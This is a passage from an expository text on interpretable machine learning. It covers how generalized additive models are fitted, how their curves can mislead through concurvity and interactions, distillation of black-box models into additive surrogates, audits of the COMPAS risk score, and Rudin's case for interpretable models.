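The models' curves differed much more than their accuracy. On a dataset from the debate over COMPAS, covering 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the spline GAM had an AUC of 74.3% and FLAM 74.2%. Yet predicted risk rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model and did not depend on it at all in FLAM. The spline model also showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM with an AUC of 74.5% showed almost none. Someone who fitted only one of these models could have drawn a confident but possibly wrong conclusion about racial bias.

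An ordinary EBM fits the features in turn, whereas the variant always fits the one that reduces the error most, which concentrates the weight on a few strong features. If those features already carry most of the information in race, the race curve stays flat. The flat curve correctly describes how the model uses the race feature, but it is not evidence that the predictions are free of racial bias, because the model can get the same information from other features.

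Using few features can also reduce accuracy in small groups. The table shows how loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the ordinary EBM with the variant. The Adult dataset comes from the US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Group | People | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% |
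| COMPAS | White | 2,103 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS | Asian | 31 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS | Native American | 11 | −2.3% |
| Adult | everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% |
| Adult | White | 27,816 | +5.2% |
| Adult | "Other" race | 271 | +19.1% |

The groups of 31 and 11 people are too small to support a conclusion, and their results point in opposite directions. The Adult result is based on more people, but there the variant was worse for everyone. Deleting the race column from the ordinary EBM gives cleaner evidence. On Adult, this raised the loss by 5.6% for the 311 people in the census category for Native Americans but by only 0.15% overall, so an overall accuracy figure would hardly change.

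The fitting method also determines whether a curve can jump. In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, one column records how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. The EBM and FLAM curves for this column show a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. That is the column's average, which replaced missing measurements, and patients without a measurement were usually healthier. The spline could not drop so suddenly, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk for patients whose actual measurements fell in that range.

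Jumps in a shape function can be artifacts of the fitting method. The EBM's blood-pressure curve dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. In another test, they kept the patients' features but generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model. The tree-based GAMs still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, where the true curve had neither. At least some of the steps in the original graph may therefore be artifacts too.

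In tests of this kind, a method usually recovered the true curves best when a model of the same type had generated the outcomes. Judged by their worst results across five generators, FLAM and the XGBoost model did best, ahead of the EBM and the spline. High accuracy was the poorest guide to correct curves for splines. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, and they may be right for large tables, but they did not test the small datasets on which a preference for smooth curves ought to help. (One of them, Caruana, helped develop the EBM.)

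Analysts don't know what process generated real data, so it makes sense to fit more than one kind of GAM and compare the graphs. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) overlays the curves from four fitting procedures and gives the rule that if two procedures disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. This rule is safe only when the features are close to independent. When they are strongly related, both procedures may have converged, and their curves may be equally good.

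### Features that can stand in for each other

Suppose a hospital's table contains two identical columns for age, and each extra year adds 0.04 to the log-odds of death. A GAM can give the two columns slopes of 0.04 and 0, 0.02 and 0.02, or 0.10 and −0.06. All three models make the same prediction for every patient, but in the third, one of the two age graphs shows risk falling as patients get older.

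Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani called this problem *concurvity* in 1989. It arises whenever some function of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. In the simplest case, h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) for every row of the table, and then

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \bigl[f_1(x_1) + c\,h_1(x_1)\bigr] + \bigl[f_2(x_2) - c\,h_2(x_2)\bigr]$$

for any number c. The data cannot determine c, so the fitting method does, through its starting point, its smoothing or the order in which it visits the features.

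Two features can make correlated contributions to a GAM even when the features themselves are uncorrelated, so checking the columns for correlation is not enough. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give the example of a feature Z that follows a bell curve around zero and its absolute value, |Z|. The two have zero correlation because |Z| is as likely to be large when Z is negative as when it is positive. But a GAM can fit a V-shaped curve to Z, which makes its contribution identical to that of |Z|. When they trained a neural additive model on these columns, the two contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

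*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives a more realistic example, using artificial data with seven features. The outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 5 is nearly the square of feature 3. A neural additive model had a typical error of 0.528 with features 1, 5 and 6, 0.539 with features 1, 3 and 6, and 0.521 with all seven. Differences of 0.01 are about as large as the variation between random starts, and most of the error in every case comes from noise that no model could predict. Someone comparing the errors would therefore have little reason to doubt a graph that attributed feature 5's effect to feature 3.

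*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity that holds in the whole population from concurvity that holds only at the training points, where flexible curves happen to match. In the first case, no amount of data can separate the features. In the second, a larger sample may separate them, but the size required depends on how flexible the curves are. Concurvity is therefore a particular worry for neural additive models, which can fit almost any curve.

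Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. It is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\bigr)\bigr|,$$

where p is the number of features. A setting λ decides how heavily R counts. On California Housing, the contributions of a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out before the penalty, and with the penalty both were small. The value of R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. They regard this as a modest price. It is an increase of more than a tenth, though, and it would be hard to justify if the model's main job were to price houses. A weaker penalty costs less.

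The penalty does not show which feature should get the credit. With two identical columns, it pushes the model to use only one, and the random start determines which. Similarly, in the housing data, some runs with the penalty relied on latitude and others on longitude. Each model was easier to read, but an analyst who had trained only one would not have known about the alternative. The penalty did better in a test where the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, since the model selected that one more often.

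A penalty that makes correlated features compete is also in tension with Chang and colleagues' advice, because it could flatten the race curve, as the sparse variant of the EBM did, and leave the racial pattern in other columns. Siems and colleagues leave the effect on fairness to later work.

Zhang, Martinelli and John object that the penalty removes only linear correlation. They trained models on the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As they strengthened the penalty, the two contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the separate effects remained hard to interpret. They would rather show experts several good models than one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) does this for MIMIC-II with 100 sets of curves, all from models whose loss is within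 about 1% of the best. Many of the curves follow the same trend, but some do not. A rise that appears in all 100 deserves more confidence than one that appears only in the model an analyst fitted.

### Dividing an effect between curves and pairs

GA2Ms have another ambiguity, which remains even if the features are independent. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the model's output is x₁x₂. One way to write this model is as two flat curves plus a heat map of x₁x₂. A reader would conclude from the flat curves that neither feature matters on its own.

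Alternatively, the analyst can require every term except the constant to average zero. The constant is then the average output, 1/4. The *main effect* of x₁, meaning its one-feature curve, is the average output at each value of x₁ minus the constant. This is 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4 when x₁ is 1, and 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 when x₁ is 0. The same is true of x₂. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects from the output.

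| x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

In this form, which leaves the predictions unchanged, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance in the output. If the rule were "either" instead of "both", so that the output was 1 when at least one feature was 1, the main effects would be the same, the constant would be 3/4, and the interaction would have the same pattern with its signs reversed.

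Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define an interaction as the part of the output that no sum of one-feature curves can represent. Their procedure, *purification*, moves everything else out of the heat map:

1. Average each row of the heat map, subtract the average from that row and add it to the first feature's curve.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature's curve.
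3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move each curve's average into the constant.

For x₁x₂, the row where x₁ is 1 contains 0 and 1, so step 1 moves their average, 1/2, into the curve for x₁. The columns now average −1/4 and +1/4, and step 2 moves these averages into the curve for x₂. The heat map now has the values in the table, and the rest of the model has them after step 4.

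The averages in steps 1 and 2 weight each cell by its frequency, so the result depends on the data as well as the model. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the interaction's share of the variance in x₁x₂ falls from 33% to about 5%. Two hospitals with the same model but different patients could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about whether an interaction matters. In practice, the weights are hard to choose when a heat map has sparse regions. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, weights based on each cell's frequency in the training data, and a mixture of the two. For models fitted to the COMPAS data, the choice substantially changed the strength of the main effects.

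Without purification, a heat map can be misleading. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The model's latitude and longitude terms had absorbed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco in a way that made sense only when the terms were added together. Purification removed this artifact.

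GA2Ms need less correction because they fit the curves before the pairs. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which was in many pairs. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Purification can't create noise, so the jaggedness must have come from noise already in the heat maps, where readers were less likely to notice it.

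### Curves for three or more outcomes

A model with several possible outcomes gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities by comparing them. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The modeler can therefore add any curve to a feature's graph without changing the predictions, as long as the same curve is added for every outcome. Zhang and colleagues (2019) plot six toy models with three outcomes each. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third, yet all six models make identical predictions.

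An outcome's curve can rise while its probability falls. For example, suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, start with equal scores, so each has a probability of 33%. As a feature increases, A's score rises by 1, B's rises by 3 and C's stays the same. A's curve goes up, but its probability falls to 11% because B's rises to 84%. Subtracting the average rise of 1.33 from all three scores makes the changes −0.33, +1.67 and −1.33. This leaves the predictions unchanged, and each curve now moves in the same direction as its probability.

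Zhang and colleagues' correction subtracts the average change at every point of every curve, adjusting the amount where necessary so that a curve rises only where the outcome's probability rises on average across the cases with that feature value. It picks the smoothest version that satisfies this condition. A curve can still point the wrong way for a particular case.

One study applied the correction to a model of nearly four million births in the United States in 2011, with survival and eleven categories of death as the outcomes. The usual graph shows the risk of each cause of death relative to survival, and almost all of these risks fall as birthweight rises. A medical expert who saw the graph asked why the causes did not differ more. They differ more in the corrected graph, where the risk of death from congenital malformations peaks at a birthweight of about 1.5 kg and the smallest babies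 have a lower risk of dying in accidents than heavier ones. The uncorrected graph was accurate about risk relative to survival, but most readers would misread what it shows.

### Which questions are hard to compute

Even with the correct shape functions plotted, some reasonable questions about a prediction are hard to answer. A doctor might ask which of a patient's measurements are enough to guarantee the classification, whatever the values of the others. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how hard this and several other questions are to answer for different kinds of GAM.

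Suppose a patient's log-odds are 1.0 above the threshold for "high risk". Changing age could lower them by at most 0.3, cholesterol by 0.5, the ST slope by 0.9 and chest pain by 1.2. Age and cholesterol together can lower them by only 0.8, so the ST slope and chest pain measurements are enough to guarantee the classification. No single measurement is enough, because changing the other three could lower the log-odds by at least 1.7. Changing chest pain alone could reverse the classification. Sorting the four numbers is enough to work this out here, but if the model allowed unrestricted interactions, an analyst might have to check every combination of features.

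The difficult part is finding the four numbers. If the feature has bins, a computer can read through the list, and if the curve is a cubic spline, it can calculate the lowest point of each piece. A neural network's curve can have so many bends that finding its lowest point is hard, even though the network has only one input. In the table, "hard" means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the model's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

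| Question | Any GAM with few values per feature | Splines, continuous features | Neural networks or boosted trees, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features that guarantee the class | easy | easy | hard |
| Fewest changes that could reverse it | easy | easy | hard |
| Can this feature ever affect the class? | hard | easy | hard |
| Shapley values of a numerical output | easy | easy | hard |
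| Shapley values of a yes-or-no output | hard | hard | hard |

The result for boosted trees should rarely affect EBM users, because a standard EBM uses bins and so belongs in the first column. Bassan and colleagues recommend binning to make hard questions easy.

The third row shows continuous features making the problem easier, although they usually make problems harder. Suppose the age curve varies by only 0.1. Age can affect the classification only if some combination of the other features puts the total within 0.1 of the threshold. With binned features, the possible totals are scattered, and checking whether any falls within that narrow range can take a long search. With continuous features and smooth curves, the total passes through every value as it crosses the threshold, so any curve that isn't flat affects the classification for some inputs.

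If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value in a GAM is the value of its centred curve at that input, whether the output is a number or log-odds. The calculation is hard only for the final yes-or-no prediction, because it requires counting the combinations of feature values on each side of the threshold. When the features are binned, rounding the model's numbers makes the counting manageable. Someone who wants Shapley values for a GAM therefore has a good reason to explain the log-odds.

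Two papers from 2026 propose ways around the hard cases. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. The verifier bounds how far each feature's curve can fall within a set distance of the patient's value, tightening the bounds only until the features can be ranked. A search through the ranking then finds the smallest set of features that guarantees the class. On a breast-cancer dataset, these sets averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds to find, compared with more than 16 features and over ten minutes for methods that delete features one at a time. On the HELOC credit dataset, the sets were also smaller but took longer to find.

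The same paper tests the usual way of reading such a model, plotting each curve at many points. With 1,000 evenly spaced points per curve, the resulting sets were smaller and took only a few seconds to find, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on the other. Some of the rest may have failed for technical reasons, such as time limits. But a plot can also miss a narrow dip between two points, and such a dip is enough to break a guarantee.

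*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a neural additive model includes interactions, finding the smallest guaranteeing set is as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if the number of features per term is capped. Sorting no longer works because terms share features. In the paper's example, two terms contribute −2 and 3 when a shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, but adding up the lowest value of each term gives −4, which can never occur.

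They propose two remedies. One accepts the pessimistic total of −4, which keeps the guarantee valid but may include more features than necessary. The other restricts the model's interactions to small, separate groups of features and finds the true minimum by treating each group as a single term. On HELOC, the second remedy needed 21% of the features on average, while the two methods that delete features one at a time needed 55% and 62%. But the groups have to stay small. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed terms with four features in a model of bicycle rentals, the search became much harder to finish.

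## Fitting an additive model to a black box's outputs

The pneumonia GAM's curves describe only that GAM. To learn how an existing black box uses age, an analyst can distil the black box into a GAM of the same kind and use that GAM as a global surrogate.

Distillation into a GAM goes as follows:

1. Collect rows like those the black box will meet in use. They need no true labels.
2. Run the black box once on each row and record its output. For a classifier, convert the probability into log-odds.
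3. Fit a GAM to these outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on rows held back from the fit.
5. If the match is close enough, plot the curves and read each one as the black box's typical response to that feature.

If F is the black box and there are T rows, step 3 chooses the constant h₀ and the curves hᵢ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i(x_i^t)\Bigr)^2.$$

For the 14,199 patients in the pneumonia data, this takes 14,199 queries, fewer than LIME makes for three patients at its default settings. Every query is about a real patient, so the curves do not depend on the black box's outputs for impossible records. However, the curves also cannot be used to predict what the black box would do with an unusual record.

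### Two sizes of network, five tables

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues tested the method on neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained one network on each of five tables: hourly bike rentals, loan risk scores, events recorded by a telescope, the pneumonia patients, and credit data from a competition run by the company FICO. They fitted two GAMs to each network's outputs, one made of boosted trees and one of splines.

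They compared these with curves from other methods. *Partial dependence* sets a feature to a single value in every row, say a temperature of 10, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the network's outputs. Repeating this for other temperatures traces a curve. Another method computes Shapley values for every row and averages them across rows with the same temperature. The table shows the typical gap between the network's output and the sum of each method's curves. The last three columns are in log-odds.

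| Curves from | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distillation, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Distillation has the smallest gap on all five tables, as expected, because it is the only method here that minimises this gap. How closely its curves match the network varies. A gap of 0.15 in log-odds changes the odds by about 16%, so the FICO curves describe their network well, but a gap of 1.78 changes the odds by a factor of six. On bike rentals, the network's typical error against the true rentals was 0.38, and the curves differed from the network by more than twice that amount.

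Smaller networks were easier to imitate. When the network had a single hidden layer of eight units, the tree-based GAM's gap fell to 0.64 on bike rentals and 1.12 on the telescope data, though it rose slightly on FICO.

The Shapley row understates how well Shapley values work for individual cases. Adding up each hour's own Shapley values predicted true rentals with an error of 0.37. Averaging the values into curves first raised the error to 1.02. The averaging discards any part of temperature's effect that depended on the other columns.

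Tan and colleagues also checked that the curves describe the network and not just the data. They generated 50,000 rows from a formula that adds up eight one-feature terms, some with sharp corners, and trained a large and a small network on them. The large network had a typical error of 0.14 and the small one 0.48. A GAM fitted directly to the data would have recovered the formula almost perfectly, so any departure from the formula in the distilled curves had to come from the networks. The small network's curves were further from the formula than the large network's. The curves also helped to predict mistakes. On points where the large network's curves departed from the formula, its error was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall.

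Another test used a network trained on pneumonia data in which experts had sorted blood oxygen and breathing rate into ranges. The surrogate received the original numbers, but its curves had steps at the boundaries of those ranges.

The most practical example comes from the FICO data, where the competition's organisers encouraged entrants to make the prediction rise or fall steadily with each of 16 features. The distilled curves moved in the expected direction for all but one, the number of months since an applicant last opened an account. Tan and colleagues then queried the network directly, changing only that feature, and the prediction moved the wrong way for 70% of applicants. This is a good way to use a surrogate, because they used the curve to find a possible problem and then checked it on the network itself.

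### A more cautious second version

The 2018 text concludes that the distilled explanations are "faithful representations of the complex teacher model". Tan, Hooker and colleagues later rewrote the paper as *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (first draft 2018, revised journal version 2023), in which they claim much less. They now write that if the black box contains interactions, no single additive explanation is the right one. Each method divides an interaction among the features in its own way, and all the divisions are valid.

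They still find that distilled curves are generally the most accurate additive explanations, but say that explanations with interactions tend to be even more accurate. Their results only partly support the claim about interactions. Adding pairs to the tree-based GAM cut its error from 0.98 to 0.60 on bike rentals and from 2.35 to 2.13 on loans, but made almost no difference on the other three tables. A single decision tree did better than the additive curves on two tables and worse on three.

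The main comparison in the revised paper scores each explanation by how well it predicts the true labels, whereas the 2018 version also reported fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the black box's outputs. On the pneumonia data, the distilled GAM typically missed the network's log-odds by 0.35, even though both had an AUC of 82.2%.

### A product that leaves no trace

The smallest example of a lost interaction has two independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with probability ½, and a black box that multiplies them: f = x₁x₂. The two features determine the output completely. Since each feature has only two values, any curve for it is a straight line, so every additive model has the form c + ax₁ + bx₂. Its average squared error is

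$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1x_2 - c - ax_1 - bx_2)^2\bigr] = 1 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2,$$

because the products x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ all average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The error is smallest when a, b and c are all zero. The best additive imitation therefore outputs 0 for every row, and both of its curves are flat.

An analyst who measures fidelity will notice the problem here, because the surrogate's R² is 0. But a surrogate can have a high overall R² and still have a misleading curve for a particular feature. Suppose the black box is 3x₃ + x₁x₂, where x₃ is another independent ±1 feature. The output now has a variance of 10, and 3x₃ accounts for 9 of it. The surrogate reaches an R² of 0.9 with a steep line for x₃ and flat lines for x₁ and x₂. A reader would probably accept that fidelity and conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, although changing x₁ always moves the output by 2.

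The curves also depend on which rows are in the table. If x₁ is +1 for 90% of rows, its mean is 0.8, and the best additive approximation of x₁x₂ is 0.8x₂, with an R² of 0.64. If x₁ is +1 for only 10% of rows, the best approximation is −0.8x₂. Two hospitals whose patients differ in this way could therefore distil the same black box correctly and get opposite curves for x₂.

Tan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they added interactions to their artificial formula. Adding x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, left the curve for x₂ unchanged. Adding |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄| changed the curve for x₄, because that term's average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄|+1), which peaks at x₄ = 0. A distilled curve captures only the part of an interaction that remains after averaging over the other feature.

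### Shapley values as pieces of an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that if the black box is itself a GAM without interactions, a feature's Shapley value is a point on the feature's centred curve. This is because learning the feature's value changes the expected output by the same amount whichever other features are already known. The result holds even for strongly correlated features, provided the method draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, as KernelSHAP does.

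For any other black box, Bordt and von Luxburg split the output into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the features together. The first two kinds of function are

$$f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j] + \mathbb{E}[f],$$

where each average runs over the features that are not listed. They call the whole sum the *Shapley-GAM*. It reproduces the black box exactly, but with ten features it has 1,024 terms. A feature's Shapley value is its own function plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

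$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

In the product example, f₁ and f₂ are zero and the pair function is x₁x₂, so each feature's Shapley value is +½ when the signs agree and −½ when they differ. In a plot against x₁, the values form two clusters at each value of x₁, and a line through their averages is flat. The scatter shows the interaction, which both the averaged line and the distilled curve miss. Such scatter is common in Shapley plots. Under KernelSHAP's way of drawing unknown features, it can come only from interactions or from errors in estimating the values.

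To show how many features a model's interactions involve, Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which report interactions among up to n features separately and share out only those among more than n. They applied these to a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts income from ten features. The ordinary Shapley values for age were scattered around a trend, and the scatter shrank as n increased, until at n = 10 the values formed a single curve. A random forest on the same task also relied on interactions among many features. For such models, the scatter disappears from the plots only after most of the effect has moved into interaction terms with too many features to plot.

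In KernelSHAP's version of the decomposition, fᵢ is the centred partial-dependence curve. When the features are independent, distillation also approaches this curve with enough data, and the Shapley values at each point average to it, so the methods can differ only through estimation error. On the loan data, partial dependence had a gap of 3.85 and distillation 1.74, so much of that difference probably comes from related columns.

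### Close imitations that use the wrong columns

When columns are correlated, a surrogate can have high fidelity and still misrepresent which columns the black box uses. The bike data contain both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. Suppose a black box's output is a linear function of the temperature alone. A surrogate that used only the feeling temperature would reproduce 0.988², or 97.6%, of the variation in the output. One that divided the effect equally between the two columns would reproduce 99.4%. Either surrogate would pass almost any test of fidelity while showing a strong effect for the feeling temperature, which the black box never uses.

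Enough boosting would move the whole effect to the right column, because only that column gives a perfect match. But the remaining gain is so small that software that stops when the held-out error levels off may well stop before that happens.

Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, as it should, but also in the curve for feeling temperature. They conclude that additive explanations spread effects across correlated features. But the experiment can't show whether the effect spread during distillation or was already spread in the network, which also had both features as inputs. If the network used both, the two bumps describe it correctly.

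Anyone who can query the black box can find out whether it uses the feeling temperature by changing that input alone and seeing if the output changes. The test requires unrealistic rows, but these can still show which inputs the computation uses. An outsider with only a file of scores cannot run this test.

### Comparing a score with the outcomes

Auditors of commercial risk scores are usually in that position, and *Distill-and-Compare* offers them a method. As in the Chicago police example, Tan and colleagues fit one GAM to the scores and another to the outcomes, then subtract one set of curves from the other. Because both models have the same form, quirks of that form should affect both similarly. The method also includes confidence intervals for the differences, so that auditors do not mistake noise for a finding.

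The subtraction makes sense only if the scores and the outcomes are on comparable scales. In the Chicago data, the real rate of shootings hardly rose with the score up to 350, then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues therefore transform such scores first so that they rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, as COMPAS scores already did.

They checked the method on a score whose formula was public. The score predicts whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, and gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the GAM recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other 37 features zero. This is an easy case because the formula is additive, but it shows that the procedure can avoid attributing effects to features the score doesn't use.

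On COMPAS, the number of previous offences had a similar effect in the model of the scores and the model of reoffending. The model of the scores gave African Americans and women a higher risk, and white people and men a lower one, than the model of reoffending did. It also gave eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds a low risk, although their risk was about the highest in the model of reoffending.

Each difference has several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the outcome curve is uncertain at those ages. COMPAS may also be a simpler model that cannot represent interactions between youth and other features. When Tan and colleagues allowed pair terms, they found strong interactions between very young age and features such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. A score without such terms might have to lower its risk estimates for all teenagers to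 get some of them right.

The difference on race shows that, among people with the same values in the other recorded columns, COMPAS scores vary with race in a way that recorded reoffending does not. As with ProPublica's approximation, race may only be a proxy for a missing column. The recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, as Tan and colleagues point out, so we can't treat the outcome model as a standard of fairness.

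An auditor can test for missing columns by comparing the errors of two GAMs, one fitted to the black box's score and the other to the actual outcome. If the score uses information that the auditor lacks, and that information helps to predict the outcome, both GAMs will lack it and their errors should be positively correlated. On the COMPAS data, the test indicated that at least one important feature was probably missing. The test would not detect a hidden feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, which is arguably the kind an auditor would most like to find.

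### Putting the interactions back

Two methods from 2026 use a black box to find interactions and then fit the final model to the true labels. The curves therefore describe the final model, not the black box.

Jia and colleagues use SPEX to find interactions in TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, and then include them in an explainable boosting machine. Unlike FAST, their method can find interactions among three features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by the resulting models' performance. On regression tables, their method had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for FAST and 5.2 for RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules in a random forest. On classification tables, the average ranks were 3.1, 3.8 and 4.3. These ranks show that the improvement was fairly consistent, but they don't measure its size. Six of the other methods were variants of Jia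 and colleagues' own.

The method also chose interactions more consistently than FAST. When Jia and colleagues used 200 samples instead of 500 to pick eight interactions, 82% of the picks stayed the same, compared with 55% for FAST. The method also did well with another pretrained network, TabICL, so it does not depend on TabPFN in particular.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) drops the heat maps. In its conditionally additive local models, or CALMs, a feature can have several curves, and which one applies depends on simple conditions on the other features. In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, which an ordinary GAM would average into a single curve. At 8 a.m., the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122.

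The conditions come from a black box, by default a boosted-tree model. For each row, the software varies one feature, holds the others fixed and records how the output changes. If the feature interacts with others, the resulting curves differ from row to row, and a small decision tree splits the rows into regions where the curves are more alike. For the product x₁x₂, the curve for x₁ rises in rows where x₂ is +1 and falls where x₂ is −1. One split on x₂ separates these curves perfectly, and two straight lines then reproduce the product, which the additive surrogate could not do. A tree for x₂ would add nothing, so the software discards it. Finally, boosting fits all the curves to the true labels, using only the rows in each curve's region.

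The table gives R² on three artificial datasets of 1,000 rows each.

| What the effect of a feature depends on | GAM | GA2M | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of one other feature | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The signs of two other features | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| The exact value of another feature | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first two datasets have exactly the structure that CALMs assume. The third does not, so a CALM has to approximate a smooth change with four separate curves, which it does surprisingly well.

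On 24 real datasets, CALMs did better than a GAM on 11 and equally well on the other 13. Against an EBM with pairs, they did better on one, equally well on 12 and worse on 11, so the regions recover only some of what heat maps can represent. CALMs are more compact, with about eight extra curves on average where the EBM had 14 or 15 heat maps. Refitting on five overlapping parts of the data produced the same conditions every time for 71% of features, although this figure includes features that were never split. A CALM cannot capture an interaction that its black box has not learned.

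A feature's curve can miss part of its effect, because the feature may also determine which curve applies to another feature. In the bike model, temperature has different curves before and after about 6:30 a.m. Moving a prediction from 6 to 7 a.m. therefore changes the contributions of both the hour and temperature, but the hour's curve shows only its own contribution. A dotted line on the plot marks where the temperature curve changes, and crossing it raises predicted rentals by 36 to 334 more than the hour's curve indicates.

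## Whether an additive model costs accuracy

A hospital that replaces its random forest with a GAM no longer has to worry about how faithfully a surrogate imitates the forest. The main thing it might lose is accuracy, and people disagree about how much.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should make this replacement. The argument has four steps:

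1. An explanation of a black box is a second model, and it cannot match the first one everywhere. If it did, it could do the first model's job and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation that is wrong for some people is not good enough for decisions about bail or medical treatment, because nobody can be sure which people those are.
3. On tables with meaningful columns, a careful analyst can usually build an interpretable model that predicts about as well as a black box.
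4. People who make high-stakes decisions from such tables should therefore use the interpretable model.

Step 1 is true of surrogates, but an explanation can also be incomplete without being false. A doctor who queries the forest with a lower cholesterol value learns exactly what the forest would predict for that patient. Rudin objects that such answers don't help people combine a score with facts outside the table. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to allow for it separately. With a readable formula, the judge could at least see that it was missing.

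Step 2 is too strong for some purposes. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. An imperfect explanation can reveal a major fault, although it can't show that a model has none.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. The comparison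 is good evidence that COMPAS is needlessly complicated, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and no algorithm tuned it for accuracy.

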